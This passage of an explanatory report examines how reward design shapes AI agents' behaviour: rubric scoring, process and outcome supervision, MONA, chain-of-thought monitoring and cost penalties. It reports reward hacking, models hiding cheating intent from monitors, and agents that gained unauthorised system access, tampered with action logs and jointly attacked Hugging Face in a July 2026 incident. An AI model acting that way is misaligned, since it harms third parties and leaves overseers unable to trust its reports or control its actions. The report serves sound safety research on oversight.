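Both judges marked the answers against the same test rubrics. A fault that no criterion covers would not lower either score, so the decline mainly reflects errors by the training judge, as the model learns to write what GPT-4o-mini will accept. The experiment does not show whether dropout helps with faults the rubric omits. A better judge may be a more direct remedy for judge error, since Mahmoud and colleagues saw no comparable decline with their strong judge. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini for the same amount of input text.

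Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, which weaken dropout. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50 percent chance of being left out, both will be missing only 25 percent of the time. Dropping similar criteria together improved late scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points. But the 2.8-point gain comes from the 4-billion-parameter medical model, and it disappears if the comparison uses the better of that model's two ordinary dropout runs.

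### Criteria that must hold together

In a weighted sum, enough minor points can offset a missing crucial one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests whether this causes the decline in quality by keeping the same criteria and changing only how the reward combines them.

One alternative is to group related criteria and award a group's points only if all its criteria hold. Suppose a group for the drug review contains "reports how many patients dropped out" (2 points) and "explains whether the dropouts could bias the result" (4 points). The agent gets the explanation right 10 percent of the time, whether or not it reports the number. In a weighted sum, reporting the number always earns 2 points. If both criteria must hold, reporting the number earns an average of 0.6 points, a tenth of the group's 6. Once the agent gets the explanation right 90 percent of the time, reporting the number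 earns an average of 5.4 points.

The paper's method, ProRubric, uses a language model to rewrite each rubric as two to five such groups before training. It also adds a failure clause to each group, which names something that makes the whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care.

The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model on medical questions and measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the detailed rubric for each question. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and the researchers kept out of training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

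| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum with critical criteria counting three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold jointly | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, with one overall mark out of ten | 36.7 | 34.9 |
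| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The weighted sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. Shorter answers and new weights made little difference, even though the reweighted version also ignored formatting criteria and penalized answers for meeting criteria that called for needless tests. Modest corrections to a weighted sum may therefore not be enough.

Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Mahmoud and colleagues blame the decline on what rubrics leave out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* puts more emphasis on how the points are added up. The results fit both explanations. Every method that combined the criteria differently did better than simple addition, which fits the second, but all of them left the model well below where it had started, which fits the first. ProRubric still adds up the points from different groups, and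 its answers were about three times as long as the original model's.

To see what each reward encouraged, the researchers edited answers to 300 medical cases before any training. Under the weighted sum, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Recommending a needless high-risk test changed the score by 0.3 points, less than a harmless paraphrase did. Under ProRubric, recommending the needless test lowered the score by 5.8 points, but deleting the most important recommendation still lowered it by only 2.2.

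The weighted sum reduced appropriateness in medicine, science and dialogue but improved it in creative and other writing. It also did slightly better than ProRubric on a benchmark of research questions, where breadth is part of the aim. The hospital could therefore add up points for the trials a review finds, but require the review to meet all the criteria on a dangerous dose.

Joint criteria are harder to judge. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the most common mistake was giving full credit when only some of several requirements were met. The hospital can avoid this by having the judge mark each criterion separately and a program combine the marks, much as Yu and colleagues do with essential criteria. A joint requirement that is too broad also slows training. When ProRubric merged the whole rubric into one group, all the responses within a set received the same reward in about two-thirds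 of the sets, so the model learned nothing from those sets.

### Many narrow criteria or one broad judgement

The overall mark in the table above did about as well as ProRubric, although the judge only read the original criteria and gave one mark out of ten. This is some evidence that a broad judgement can be less affected by padding than a sum of narrow ones. In science, however, the overall mark recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric.

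Narrow criteria are more precise than overall judgments. A pharmacist who sees that a review failed the criterion "says that the trial excluded patients with severe kidney disease" knows what to fix and can check whether the judge was right. She can do neither with only a mark of six out of ten. Capable judges can also disagree sharply about which of two answers is better. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two models compared science answers without a rubric. Among the comparisons that each judge decided, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's answers 90 percent of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only 1 percent.

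An agent can exploit either kind of score. Narrow criteria reward padding and half-finished points, while a broad judgement can reward length, confident wording or anything else that impresses the judge. Someone has to write the narrow criteria for every prompt, often about 30 per prompt, but a cheap model can then mark them all in one reading. A broad judgement needs no rubric, but the judge has to know enough to find the faults in perhaps a million responses without help.

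The hospital could add such a mark to the rubric score, but a small weight would probably do little. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, the trained model's rubric score rose by 13.5 percentage points, while its overall rating without the rubric fell by 1.02, or 17 percent of the scale's range. The trained model would have scored below the original on a combined reward only if the overall rating had made up more than about 44 percent of it. A smaller weight might still help during training if the agent can find answers that do well on both.

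## Choosing which parts of the work are scored

A rubric can affect only the work that the judge reads. Before the review agent hands over a draft, it may run 400 searches, fill in tables of trial results and write pages of notes to itself. The hospital has to decide which of these the score covers, and whether a step can gain or lose points because of what happens later.

### The final result or the steps towards it

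Outcome supervision scores only the final result, while in process supervision a judge scores each step. Most early research used mathematics problems, where the answer is easy to check and the model writes out its steps.

In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared scoring the reasoning steps with scoring only the final answers to school-level problems. Both methods produced about the same share of wrong answers, and scoring only the answers took less human labelling. But a model can reach the right number through two mistakes that cancel out. To get sound steps, the researchers needed either human feedback on the steps or a judge model whose scores resembled that feedback. In their best system, 3.4 percent of correct answers rested on faulty reasoning, compared with 14.0 percent for the best earlier system.

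Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). People labelled about 800,000 steps as right, wrong or neutral. The researchers trained a step judge on these labels and an outcome judge on whether the final answers were correct. A separate model then wrote 1,860 solutions to each test problem, and each judge picked the one it rated highest. The step judge's choice was correct for 78.2 percent of problems, the outcome judge's for 72.4 percent, and the most common answer for 69.6 percent. The study tested only how well the judges select among finished solutions, so it does not show what happens when a model trains against the step judge for a long time.

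The step judge estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. A solution with ten steps, each 95 percent likely to be correct, scores about 0.60. If one of those steps is only 20 percent likely to be correct, the score falls to about 0.13. The step probabilities show which step caused the drop, whereas an outcome score for a failed solution doesn't show where the error is.

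The way step scores are combined also affects how a model divides its work. If the scores are multiplied, a solution with 20 steps scored at 0.95 each gets only 0.36, so training on the product would give a model a reason to write fewer, larger steps. Training on the sum would encourage it to split the work into trivial steps.

By 2025 some developers had returned to scoring outcomes. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model largely with fixed checks on final answers. In its report on the model, DeepSeek says that steps are hard to define outside mathematics, that people cannot label enough of them and models label them poorly, and that using a model to judge steps encourages reward hacking. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba examined an automated way to label steps. A model finishes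 the solution many times from a given step, and the step's label depends on how often the model reaches the right answer. Judges trained on these labels found faulty steps less reliably than judges trained on labels from people or a strong language model. The labels share a weakness with outcome scores, because a wrong step can still lead to a right answer.

Scoring outcomes has a large advantage because the designer does not need to know how to do the work. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give the example of rewarding an agent for curing cancer. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores only outcomes and deontological if it scores actions directly, as when a developer trains a system to imitate people. They argue that a fixed consequentialist objective becomes dangerous once an agent is capable enough.

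In their model, the designer's true reward is r\*, and the agent maximises a proxy, r̂, with full knowledge of its environment. The argument compares two baselines:

- V₀ is the best expected result from a policy that contains no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. A coding agent that takes random actions on an electricity company's software would do little harm, because people would go on running the grid.
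- V̄ is the best expected result from a capable agent that pursues a goal containing no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. Marklund and colleagues assume that this is usually much worse than V₀, since a skilled agent can rearrange far more than a clumsy one.

They count a result as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between the two. If the designer describes the true reward in a message of fixed length k bits, then

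k ≥ I(r\*; r̂)

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that the proxy reveals about the true reward. Avoiding catastrophe requires so much of this information, they argue, that no designer could supply it. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount would avoid the catastrophe and still produce valuable results.

The theorem assumes a gap between the baselines and an agent that finds the best possible policy for its proxy, which no existing system does. The problem can also arise under process supervision, because an outcome in the model can be a whole sequence of observations, including test logs. Scoring more of the record is therefore not enough to avoid it. If the agent can choose its early steps for their effect on later scores, adding up the scores of all the steps still rewards it for steering the whole sequence.

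### Immediate results or later consequences

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with its own reward and the rewards that follow it. This is how a system learns to plan, but it can also learn multi-step reward hacking, in which an early step makes a later score easier to raise.

Suppose the review agent writes a ten-item checklist, then writes the review, and a judge marks the review against that checklist. A demanding checklist is more useful to the pharmacists, but an easy one produces a higher mark.

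| First step | Later mark for the review | Credit for the first step in ordinary training | Pharmacist's forecast of the checklist's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding checklist | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Easy checklist | 10 | 10 | 2 |

Ordinary training favours the easy checklist. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose using the forecast instead in *MONA* (2025), which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The reward for a step is

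I + A

where I is the immediate reward and A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. In the example, the first step has no immediate reward, so the demanding checklist scores 8 and the easy one 2.

The training procedure changes only in how it reinforces each step. After the agent takes a step, the overseer judges it, and the program makes that step more or less likely according to I + A alone. Rewards for later steps never flow back to earlier ones. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only as far as the overseer rewards it for doing so, based on the overseer's own forecasts. It gains nothing from laying groundwork whose purpose the overseer cannot see, because such a step earns no extra approval and probably takes effort.

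Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on three small tasks:

- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, with a reward for passing its own tests. Ordinary training led it to write tests that were too easy, so its reward rose while its programs got worse. With MONA, the programs did not get worse in this way.
- A language model summarised loan applications without mentioning a sensitive attribute and then made the decisions, with a reward based on biased past decisions. Ordinary training led the summaries to carry the hidden attribute anyway. MONA removed the incentive to do this, because the later decision could not raise the score of the summary.
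- In a simple grid world, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and push in more boxes. The MONA agent pushed in one.

In all three tasks, agents trained with MONA earned less of the flawed reward, as the researchers intended. With a sound reward, the same restriction would make the agent worse at the task. If an unusual search strategy finds more trials for reasons the pharmacist doesn't understand, an agent can learn it from the results under ordinary training, but MONA will discourage it if the pharmacist's forecast is low. MONA also needs a forecast for every step, and these tasks had far fewer steps than the hundreds in a drug review.

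MONA does not prevent hacking within a single step, so an agent can still write a checklist that only looks demanding. Farquhar and colleagues consider this an easier problem because the overseer has one step to examine instead of a plan spread over many steps.

A hospital using the method would also have to keep later results from influencing the forecasts. If the pharmacist noticed which checklists led to high marks and began to approve those, the agent would again gain from easy checklists. But forecasts are useful when outcomes are delayed, because a specialist can estimate today whether checking a trial's appendix will help patients, and nobody can wait five years to find out.

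### Whether to score the written reasoning

Many current models write working text, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. In the mathematics experiments, the scored steps were written reasoning, so process supervision meant scoring the chain of thought. But a judge can score an agent's searches and the files the agent opened without reading its chain of thought.

The notes are tempting to score because they often show a fault before anything else does. If the review agent writes that it will skip the appendices because nobody checks them, the hospital could deduct points. The agent can avoid the penalty by reading the appendices or by skipping them without writing about it. In the second case, the score improves even though the work doesn't, and the hospital loses a source of information about the agent.

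In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that penalising reasoning that showed an intention to cheat helped at first, but with stronger optimisation the model kept cheating while its reasoning revealed less. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains the company's interest in "monitorability", which is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model is more monitorable when it writes down its intention to cheat.

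Developers can therefore use reasoning that the reward doesn't score to check for problems the reward misses. After its agents attacked another company in July 2026, OpenAI searched the reasoning and actions in millions of past runs. It found that forms of cheating had become more common over the training runs behind the attack. The rewards had not revealed this increase. OpenAI also estimates, in hindsight, that its current monitoring of reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke in.

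OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its automated graders do not receive the model's reasoning during training, but in some earlier runs they had scored the chain of thought by accident. OpenAI found no sign that this had made the reasoning less informative. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. However, accidental grading is a weak test of what would happen if a developer deliberately rewarded good-looking reasoning over a long period.

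Hiding the reasoning from the grader may not fully protect it. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025), Drori, Marks and colleagues found that rewarding only the output can make the unscored reasoning less informative. They identify two causes. First, the same model writes the reasoning and the output, so a habit of producing acceptable-looking output can spread to the reasoning. Second, the output depends on the reasoning, so training reinforces whatever reasoning tends to come before a well-scored output, including reasoning that merely looks harmless. The researchers reduced both effects by changing the training method, so developers have some options besides accepting the loss.

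Monitoring can also become selection. OpenAI now notifies staff about worrying reasoning, who can stop the experiment in severe cases. If a company repeatedly discarded models whose reasoning raised alarms, it would be selecting for reasoning that raises none. Stopping a few runs creates far less selection pressure than scoring a million responses, but the company should still keep some checks that it doesn't use to decide which runs to stop or which models to discard.

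For the drug review, the hospital can ask the agent for a methods section and separate working notes. The methods section explains how the agent weighed each trial, and the judge scores it as part of the review. The judge does not score the notes, but the hospital reads a sample of them to find out whether the score is encouraging something the hospital did not intend. This loses some training signal, because the hospital will sometimes see a bad plan in the notes and have to penalise the resulting work rather than the notes themselves. The loss is worth accepting as long as the hospital has few other ways to discover such plans.

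### The end state or the actions behind it

An agent writing a review may need a trial's unpublished results. It could find them in a regulator's public report, or it could get them by logging in with a pharmacist's password that it found in a file. The review would contain the same figures either way, so a judge who reads only the review will give both approaches the same score.

OpenAI used a score of this kind in July 2026, when agents took ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. In each task, the agent has to use a specified software flaw to break in and retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves the break-in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the instructions allowed only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. But OpenAI did not check how the agents obtained their flags, so a flag from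 any source would have passed.

Only the flag counted, so an agent got no credit for correctly reporting that a task was impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

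OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but according to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, about 1,200 of them found a shared channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran code on its production systems, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories, but the score did not reflect the attack or the messages.

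#### What earlier training had rewarded

The July tasks were an evaluation, so the agents brought their habits from earlier training. OpenAI's report gives two examples of what that training had rewarded. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It gained access to where the original was stored, copied it, and earned a positive reward. Another had to publish a post with a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent gave itself full control of the system and changed the time, which also earned a reward.

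In both cases the end state matched the request. OpenAI's later review found that probing of systems outside the task became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. The theory of omitted outcomes predicts this increase, but the review does not compare the run with one that penalised such probing.

In preliminary experiments, the company also found that its ordinary product instructions and software reduced the agents' tendency to compromise systems in ExploitGym more than 100-fold. Both settings used the same kind of score, so the score alone cannot explain the behaviour. Large budgets also contributed, because agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the message board.

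#### What the agents were after

The two reports agree on the main events but differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions to their tasks. METR concludes that they seemed mainly interested in how the scoring program worked. In their written reasoning, the agents wrongly assumed that a second check would read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained by forbidden means. Many therefore looked for ways to make those means look permitted.

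METR had an AI system label the motives expressed by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent motive | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
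| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The same system judged that about 60 percent of the agents were motivated mainly by the scorer and about 30 percent by solutions or other records. METR did not have time to inspect these labels carefully, and it notes that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The labelling model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. The numbers support the claim that most agents expressed an interest in the scorer, but they are weak evidence about which motive caused an agent to join. A model's written reasoning may also be an incomplete account of what produced its behaviour.

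Score-seeking alone does not explain some of the agents' behaviour. Agents shared discoveries that had no clear benefit for their own tasks, and some ran experiments for the group that were likely to make their own tasks fail. OpenAI suspects that this came from training that rewarded models for working together through an official tool. If so, the missing check on flags was not the only problem with the scope of the reward, since rewarding cooperation in one setting encouraged it in another where nobody wanted it.

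#### Scoring the actions

The obvious remedy, scoring how the agent got its result, takes more than a new line in the rubric because the agent may tamper with the record of its actions. In the incident, the agents already expected a check on their actions, which led them to direct some of their effort at the record. METR found small-scale tampering in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed had affected the final logs its graders and monitors receive, a stronger claim than METR's findings support. A developer should keep the records out of the agent's reach and penalise even failed attempts to change them.

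The check that the agents imagined was also narrow. It would have tested whether the flag came from the specified flaw, but not whether the agent had broken into another company along the way. The hospital could likewise confirm that every figure in a review came from an opened file and still miss the stolen password. Some actions need a limit that applies across the whole task, or a penalty for the harm they cause.

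Scoring every action would discourage useful initiative. OpenAI points out that developers sometimes want a capable agent to find hidden shortcuts, which makes the boundary hard to draw in training. The regulator's report in the example is a good shortcut that people might not have listed in advance. A judge could let the agent choose its route and intervene only when it uses access that nobody gave it.

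The judge also has to see enough of the work together. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a long-running model that failed in ways the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and added monitoring of whole trajectories, the full sequences of actions in a task. Finding a password, testing a connection and downloading a table can each look ordinary in a log of 400 actions, but a judge who sees them in order is more likely to recognise a break-in.

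The table gives the choice at each boundary. A developer can choose differently for different parts of the same task.

| What the score covers | Behaviour it favours | Behaviour it ignores | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final result | Any method that reaches the result | Faulty steps that end in a right answer | The result is easy to check and better methods may exist |
| Intermediate steps | Work that the judge recognises as sound | Good methods that the judge does not know | The result is late or hard to check, but experts can judge the steps |
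| Later consequences | Planning, including preparation for a higher score later | Whether an overseer would have approved the plan | The final reward is reliable and the agent has little influence over how it is measured |
| Immediate reward and a forecast | Steps that look useful to the overseer | Benefits that the overseer cannot foresee | The agent could spread a hack over several steps, and the overseer can judge each one |
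| Written reasoning | Reasoning that looks sound to the judge | Plans that the agent does not write down | The reasoning is part of the product, and other checks can reveal misconduct |
| Output and actions, with the reasoning unscored | Good work, however the agent describes its plans | Bad plans that do not affect the scored work | The developer needs the reasoning as an independent check |
| End state | Persistence and inventive routes | Forbidden routes and damage elsewhere | The environment rules out harmful routes, and every task is possible or gives credit for reporting that it is not |
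| Actions as well as the end state | Permitted routes, or records that make a route look permitted | Harm that the records or the judge miss | Some routes are unacceptable, and the agent cannot alter the records |

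## Charging an AI system for the costs it causes

A judge who reads every action in the agent's log can still fail to count the time and resources those actions use. The review agent uses computing power, pharmacists have to read what it writes, and someone has to update the review when a new trial appears. If the agent floods a public trial register with requests, other users have to wait, and if it borrows a pharmacist's password, the security staff have to investigate. A score for the quality of the review includes none of these burdens, so the agent has no reason to reduce them.

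The hospital can subtract a penalty for a cost from the reward, set a hard limit on the cost, or exclude it from the reward and leave someone else to manage it.

| Cost | Price inside the reward | Hard limit | Carve-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Deduct points for processor time | Stop the run when it reaches its budget | The IT department pays and chooses the settings |
| Response length | Deduct points per page | Reject reviews over ten pages | An editor shortens the review |
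| Reviewers' time | Deduct points per minute of checking | Return any draft that takes more than an hour | The pharmacy plans its own hours |
| Later maintenance | Deduct points for the forecast work of updating | Require a source and page number for every figure | A librarian keeps reviews up to date |
| Side effects on other people or systems | Deduct points for each change outside the task | Give read-only access to shared databases | A security team watches for damage and repairs it |
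| Acts beyond the authority given | Deduct points for each one in the log | Withhold the passwords that would allow them | A manager decides every request for more access |

Pricing a cost lets the agent weigh it against the benefit, but the hospital must be able to measure the cost and convert it into points. A limit needs no conversion, but it gives the agent no reason to stay well below it. A carve-out, which excludes a cost from the agent's score, suits costs that the agent barely controls. If the agent does control them, it can shift work to whoever pays, much as dialysis facilities saved on EPO while Medicare paid for the transfusions.

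### Putting a price on reviewers' time

Suppose the agent can write either of two drafts about the new blood thinner. Draft A scores 0.80 for quality and takes the pharmacists 90 minutes to review. Draft B scores 0.76 and takes 30 minutes.

| Price per minute | Draft A | Draft B | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.76 | A |
| 0.0005 | 0.755 | 0.745 | A |
| 0.00067 | 0.74 | 0.74 | Equal |
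| 0.001 | 0.71 | 0.73 | B |
| 0.01 | −0.10 | 0.46 | B |

Draft A is better by 0.04 and takes 60 minutes longer, so the choice switches at 0.04/60, or about 0.00067 per minute.

To set the price, the hospital has to decide what quality is worth. If a pharmacist's minute costs £1 and a perfect review is worth £1,000 more than a useless one, the right price is 0.001 per minute. Draft A is worth its extra hour only if a perfect review is worth over £1,500 more than a useless one. That might be true for a blood thinner that thousands of patients will take, but probably not for a new brand of antacid, so a single price for all reviews will be wrong for some of them.

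Suppose the right charge is 0.001 per minute of review time. If the hospital charges nothing, the agent writes draft A, and the hospital loses 0.02 compared with draft B. If the hospital charges ten times too much, 0.01 per minute, the agent does better by writing a short summary that scores 0.50 and takes two minutes to read. The summary earns 0.48 after the charge, more than either full draft. At the right charge it is worth about 0.50, which is 0.23 less than draft B. In this example, overcharging does far more damage than not charging for review time.

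The agent can also reduce the charge without making its draft any easier to check properly. Suppose a pharmacist spends 60 of the 90 minutes checking draft A on figures that the draft marks as doubtful. If the agent removes the warnings and the page references, the pharmacist may read the smoother text in 30 minutes and find nothing wrong. If the quality judge also misses the faults, the draft still scores 0.80 and earns 0.77 after the charge, which beats an honest draft B at 0.73. The hospital then records an hour saved, but the draft goes to the committee with its faults uncorrected.

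One remedy is to charge for the time a careful check needs instead of the time the reviewer spent. For a random sample of drafts, a second pharmacist could trace every claim to its source by a fixed procedure. Missing page references would then increase a draft's charge because they slow the check. The hospital could also penalise hidden faults directly. But by the earlier audit formula, if it audits 5 percent of drafts and always finds the faults, it must deduct at least 0.8 to cancel a gain of 0.04, and that would take away everything the draft earned.

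### Output that outruns review

Two 2026 studies of programmers using AI tools show how review can limit the value of faster work. Neither is about models trained on a reward.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which other developers normally review before they merge it. In records of 802 developers, average pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. The paper's main estimate of the increase linked to each developer's own use of AI is smaller, at 1.46 times.

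The developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and features and bug fixes increased faster than the total. He et al. treat these checks as evidence against gaming, but not as proof that the extra code was valuable.

The extra work fell on reviewers, and the target did not measure it. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times the baseline while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by any person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

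The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed roughly flat. That is somewhat reassuring, but this rate would not reveal code that is hard to maintain or defects that take a year to appear. The company also had unusually good conditions for using AI, including no limits on spending per developer, so other firms would probably see smaller gains.

A charge for reviewers' minutes would have covered only part of this cost. The typical reviewer kept writing about three commented reviews a month while approving roughly twice as many changes without comment. An approval without comment takes little time, so a log of those minutes would have understated how much checking the code needed. He et al. recommend targets for review coverage and depth alongside the target for output.

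Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked at later stages of production. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and compared each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Three generations of tools together raised commits, the sets of changes that developers record as they work, by 180 percent. The number of projects rose by 50 percent and releases of finished software by 30 percent.

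Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human work that AI did not speed up, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort at 0.25, so one is a poor substitute for the other. In a simple one-stage model with that elasticity and equal weight on both inputs, doubling the code without adding human effort raises output by 21 percent. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26 percent.

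In four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the number of new apps generally grew, but total downloads or ratings of new apps in their first three months, used as a measure of use, did not. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them, and the data cannot show which. The study also does not cover software that companies build for their own use.

The drug committee is also limited by how many reviews its pharmacists can check. If they can check four a month and an agent writes twelve, the committee can use only four. A reward for each finished review should therefore stop at the number the pharmacists can check, or include a charge for their time.

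### Length and computation in reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought, and each token (a word or piece of a word) uses computing power. A developer can count tokens exactly, so length is one of the easiest costs to charge for in training.

*Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) analyses the simplest charge, a fixed price λ per token. The model's reward is its accuracy at length L minus the charge:

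Acc(L) − λL

The best length is where one more token adds exactly λ to accuracy. The figures below are invented to show the effect.

| Tokens | Accuracy | Reward at 0.05 per 1,000 tokens | Reward at 0.10 per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 2,000 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 4,000 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

The model should stop at 3,000 tokens under the lower per-token penalty and at 2,000 under the higher one, in both cases before it reaches its best accuracy. *Not All Tokens Matter* treats this as a fault of fixed penalties and proposes rewarding length early in training, then penalizing it once accuracy has settled. But stopping early is a mistake only if the penalty, λ, is higher than the real cost of a token. A schedule that ends at the same λ has the same best length, so any lasting gain must come from what the model learns before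 the penalty reaches that level.

Hard questions need more tokens than easy ones, so a uniform penalty on tokens can cut reasoning that the model needs. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that accuracy collapses once answers become shorter than the model needs, and uses a penalty that is more lenient on long answers. A survey, *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), describes other methods. Some adjust the penalty as the model's accuracy changes, and others state a token budget in the prompt and reward the model for keeping to it.

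The group formula can make the size of the length charge, λ, irrelevant. Suppose four attempts at a question are all correct and use 1,000, 1,100, 1,200 and 1,300 tokens. Only the length charge separates their rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ. The shortest attempt gets +1.34 and the longest −1.34, whether λ is tiny or huge. On questions that the model always answers correctly, a negligible charge pushes as hard towards brevity as a large one. The same would happen with a charge for reviewers' minutes whenever every draft in a group had the same quality score.

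Liu, Dong and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA (2025), in *DLER*, used a hard limit instead, giving zero to any answer longer than 4,000 tokens. Early in training, about half the questions gave no signal because all 16 attempts scored zero, mostly for exceeding the limit. The researchers replaced these questions, along with those that every attempt got right. To reduce noise, they also divided rewards by the spread across the whole batch instead of within each group. If the limit were replaced by a length penalty weighted by λ, this change would also stop λ from cancelling out.

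The table compares average length over five mathematics tests with accuracy on two of them. MATH is a broad set of problems, and AIME 2024 is a harder competition.

| Model | Average tokens | MATH accuracy | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, original | 7,747 | 93.6 | 55.4 |
| AdaptThink, which skips reasoning on easy questions | 5,334 | 91.4 | 53.1 |
| LC-R1, with a charge for length and useless steps | 3,671 | 90.7 | 50.2 |
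| Laser, with a charge adjusted for difficulty | 3,209 | 93.5 | 55.2 |
| DLER, with a limit of 4,000 tokens | 2,405 | 94.2 | 55.6 |
| DLER, with a tighter limit on easy questions | 2,167 | 94.2 | 53.9 |
| Nemotron-8B, original | 5,996 | 95.4 | 66.4 |
| Nemotron-8B with DLER and a limit of 6,000 tokens | 2,735 | 95.0 | 63.5 |

DLER made the DeepSeek model's answers 69 percent shorter without losing accuracy on any of the five tests. The stronger Nemotron model lost 2.9 points on the hardest test, which is less than one of its 30 problems. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss to training questions that were too easy for the model. Combining the original model with the version trained to give shorter answers recovered the lost points, with answers averaging 3,237 tokens.

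These results do not show that limits are better than penalties, because other teams trained the rival models, one of them on different questions. When Liu and colleagues tried several length penalties with their own training method, none made answers both shorter and more accurate than the rest. The training method improved results more than the choice of penalty did.

A reward can also combine a length limit with a penalty for length. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and −1 for one that exceeds the limit. It also lowers the reward for correct answers that are longer than the average correct one. Because an overlong answer scores worse than a wrong one, a struggling model does better to guess than to keep working and risk exceeding the limit.

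All these tests have short, checkable answers, so they would not detect a drug review that got worse because the agent stopped reading appendices. Charging the agent for the length of its working notes would also make those notes part of the score, which the hospital meant to avoid, and would give the agent a reason to write down less.

### Early attempts to charge for side effects

Length is a single number, but side effects can take endless forms. Before language models could act as agents, researchers looked for one general charge that would discourage side effects without a list of them. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave the agent this reward at each step:

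r − β·d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the current state of the world, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, d measures how far the two differ, and β is the price. Their measure, relative reachability, is

d(s; s′) = (1/N) × the sum over all N states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

where R(s; x) is how easily the agent can get from s to x, from 0 for impossible to 1. The measure is the average loss of options compared with the baseline.

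Suppose an agent can save time worth 1 point by walking through a vase, and breaking the vase puts six of ten possible states out of reach. Then d is 0.6, and the agent walks around the vase if β is above about 1.7. If breaking eggs also makes d 0.6 but the omelette is worth 50 points, the agent still breaks them as long as β is below about 83. A strict ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette however large the reward.

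The choice of baseline turned out to matter a great deal.

| Baseline | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
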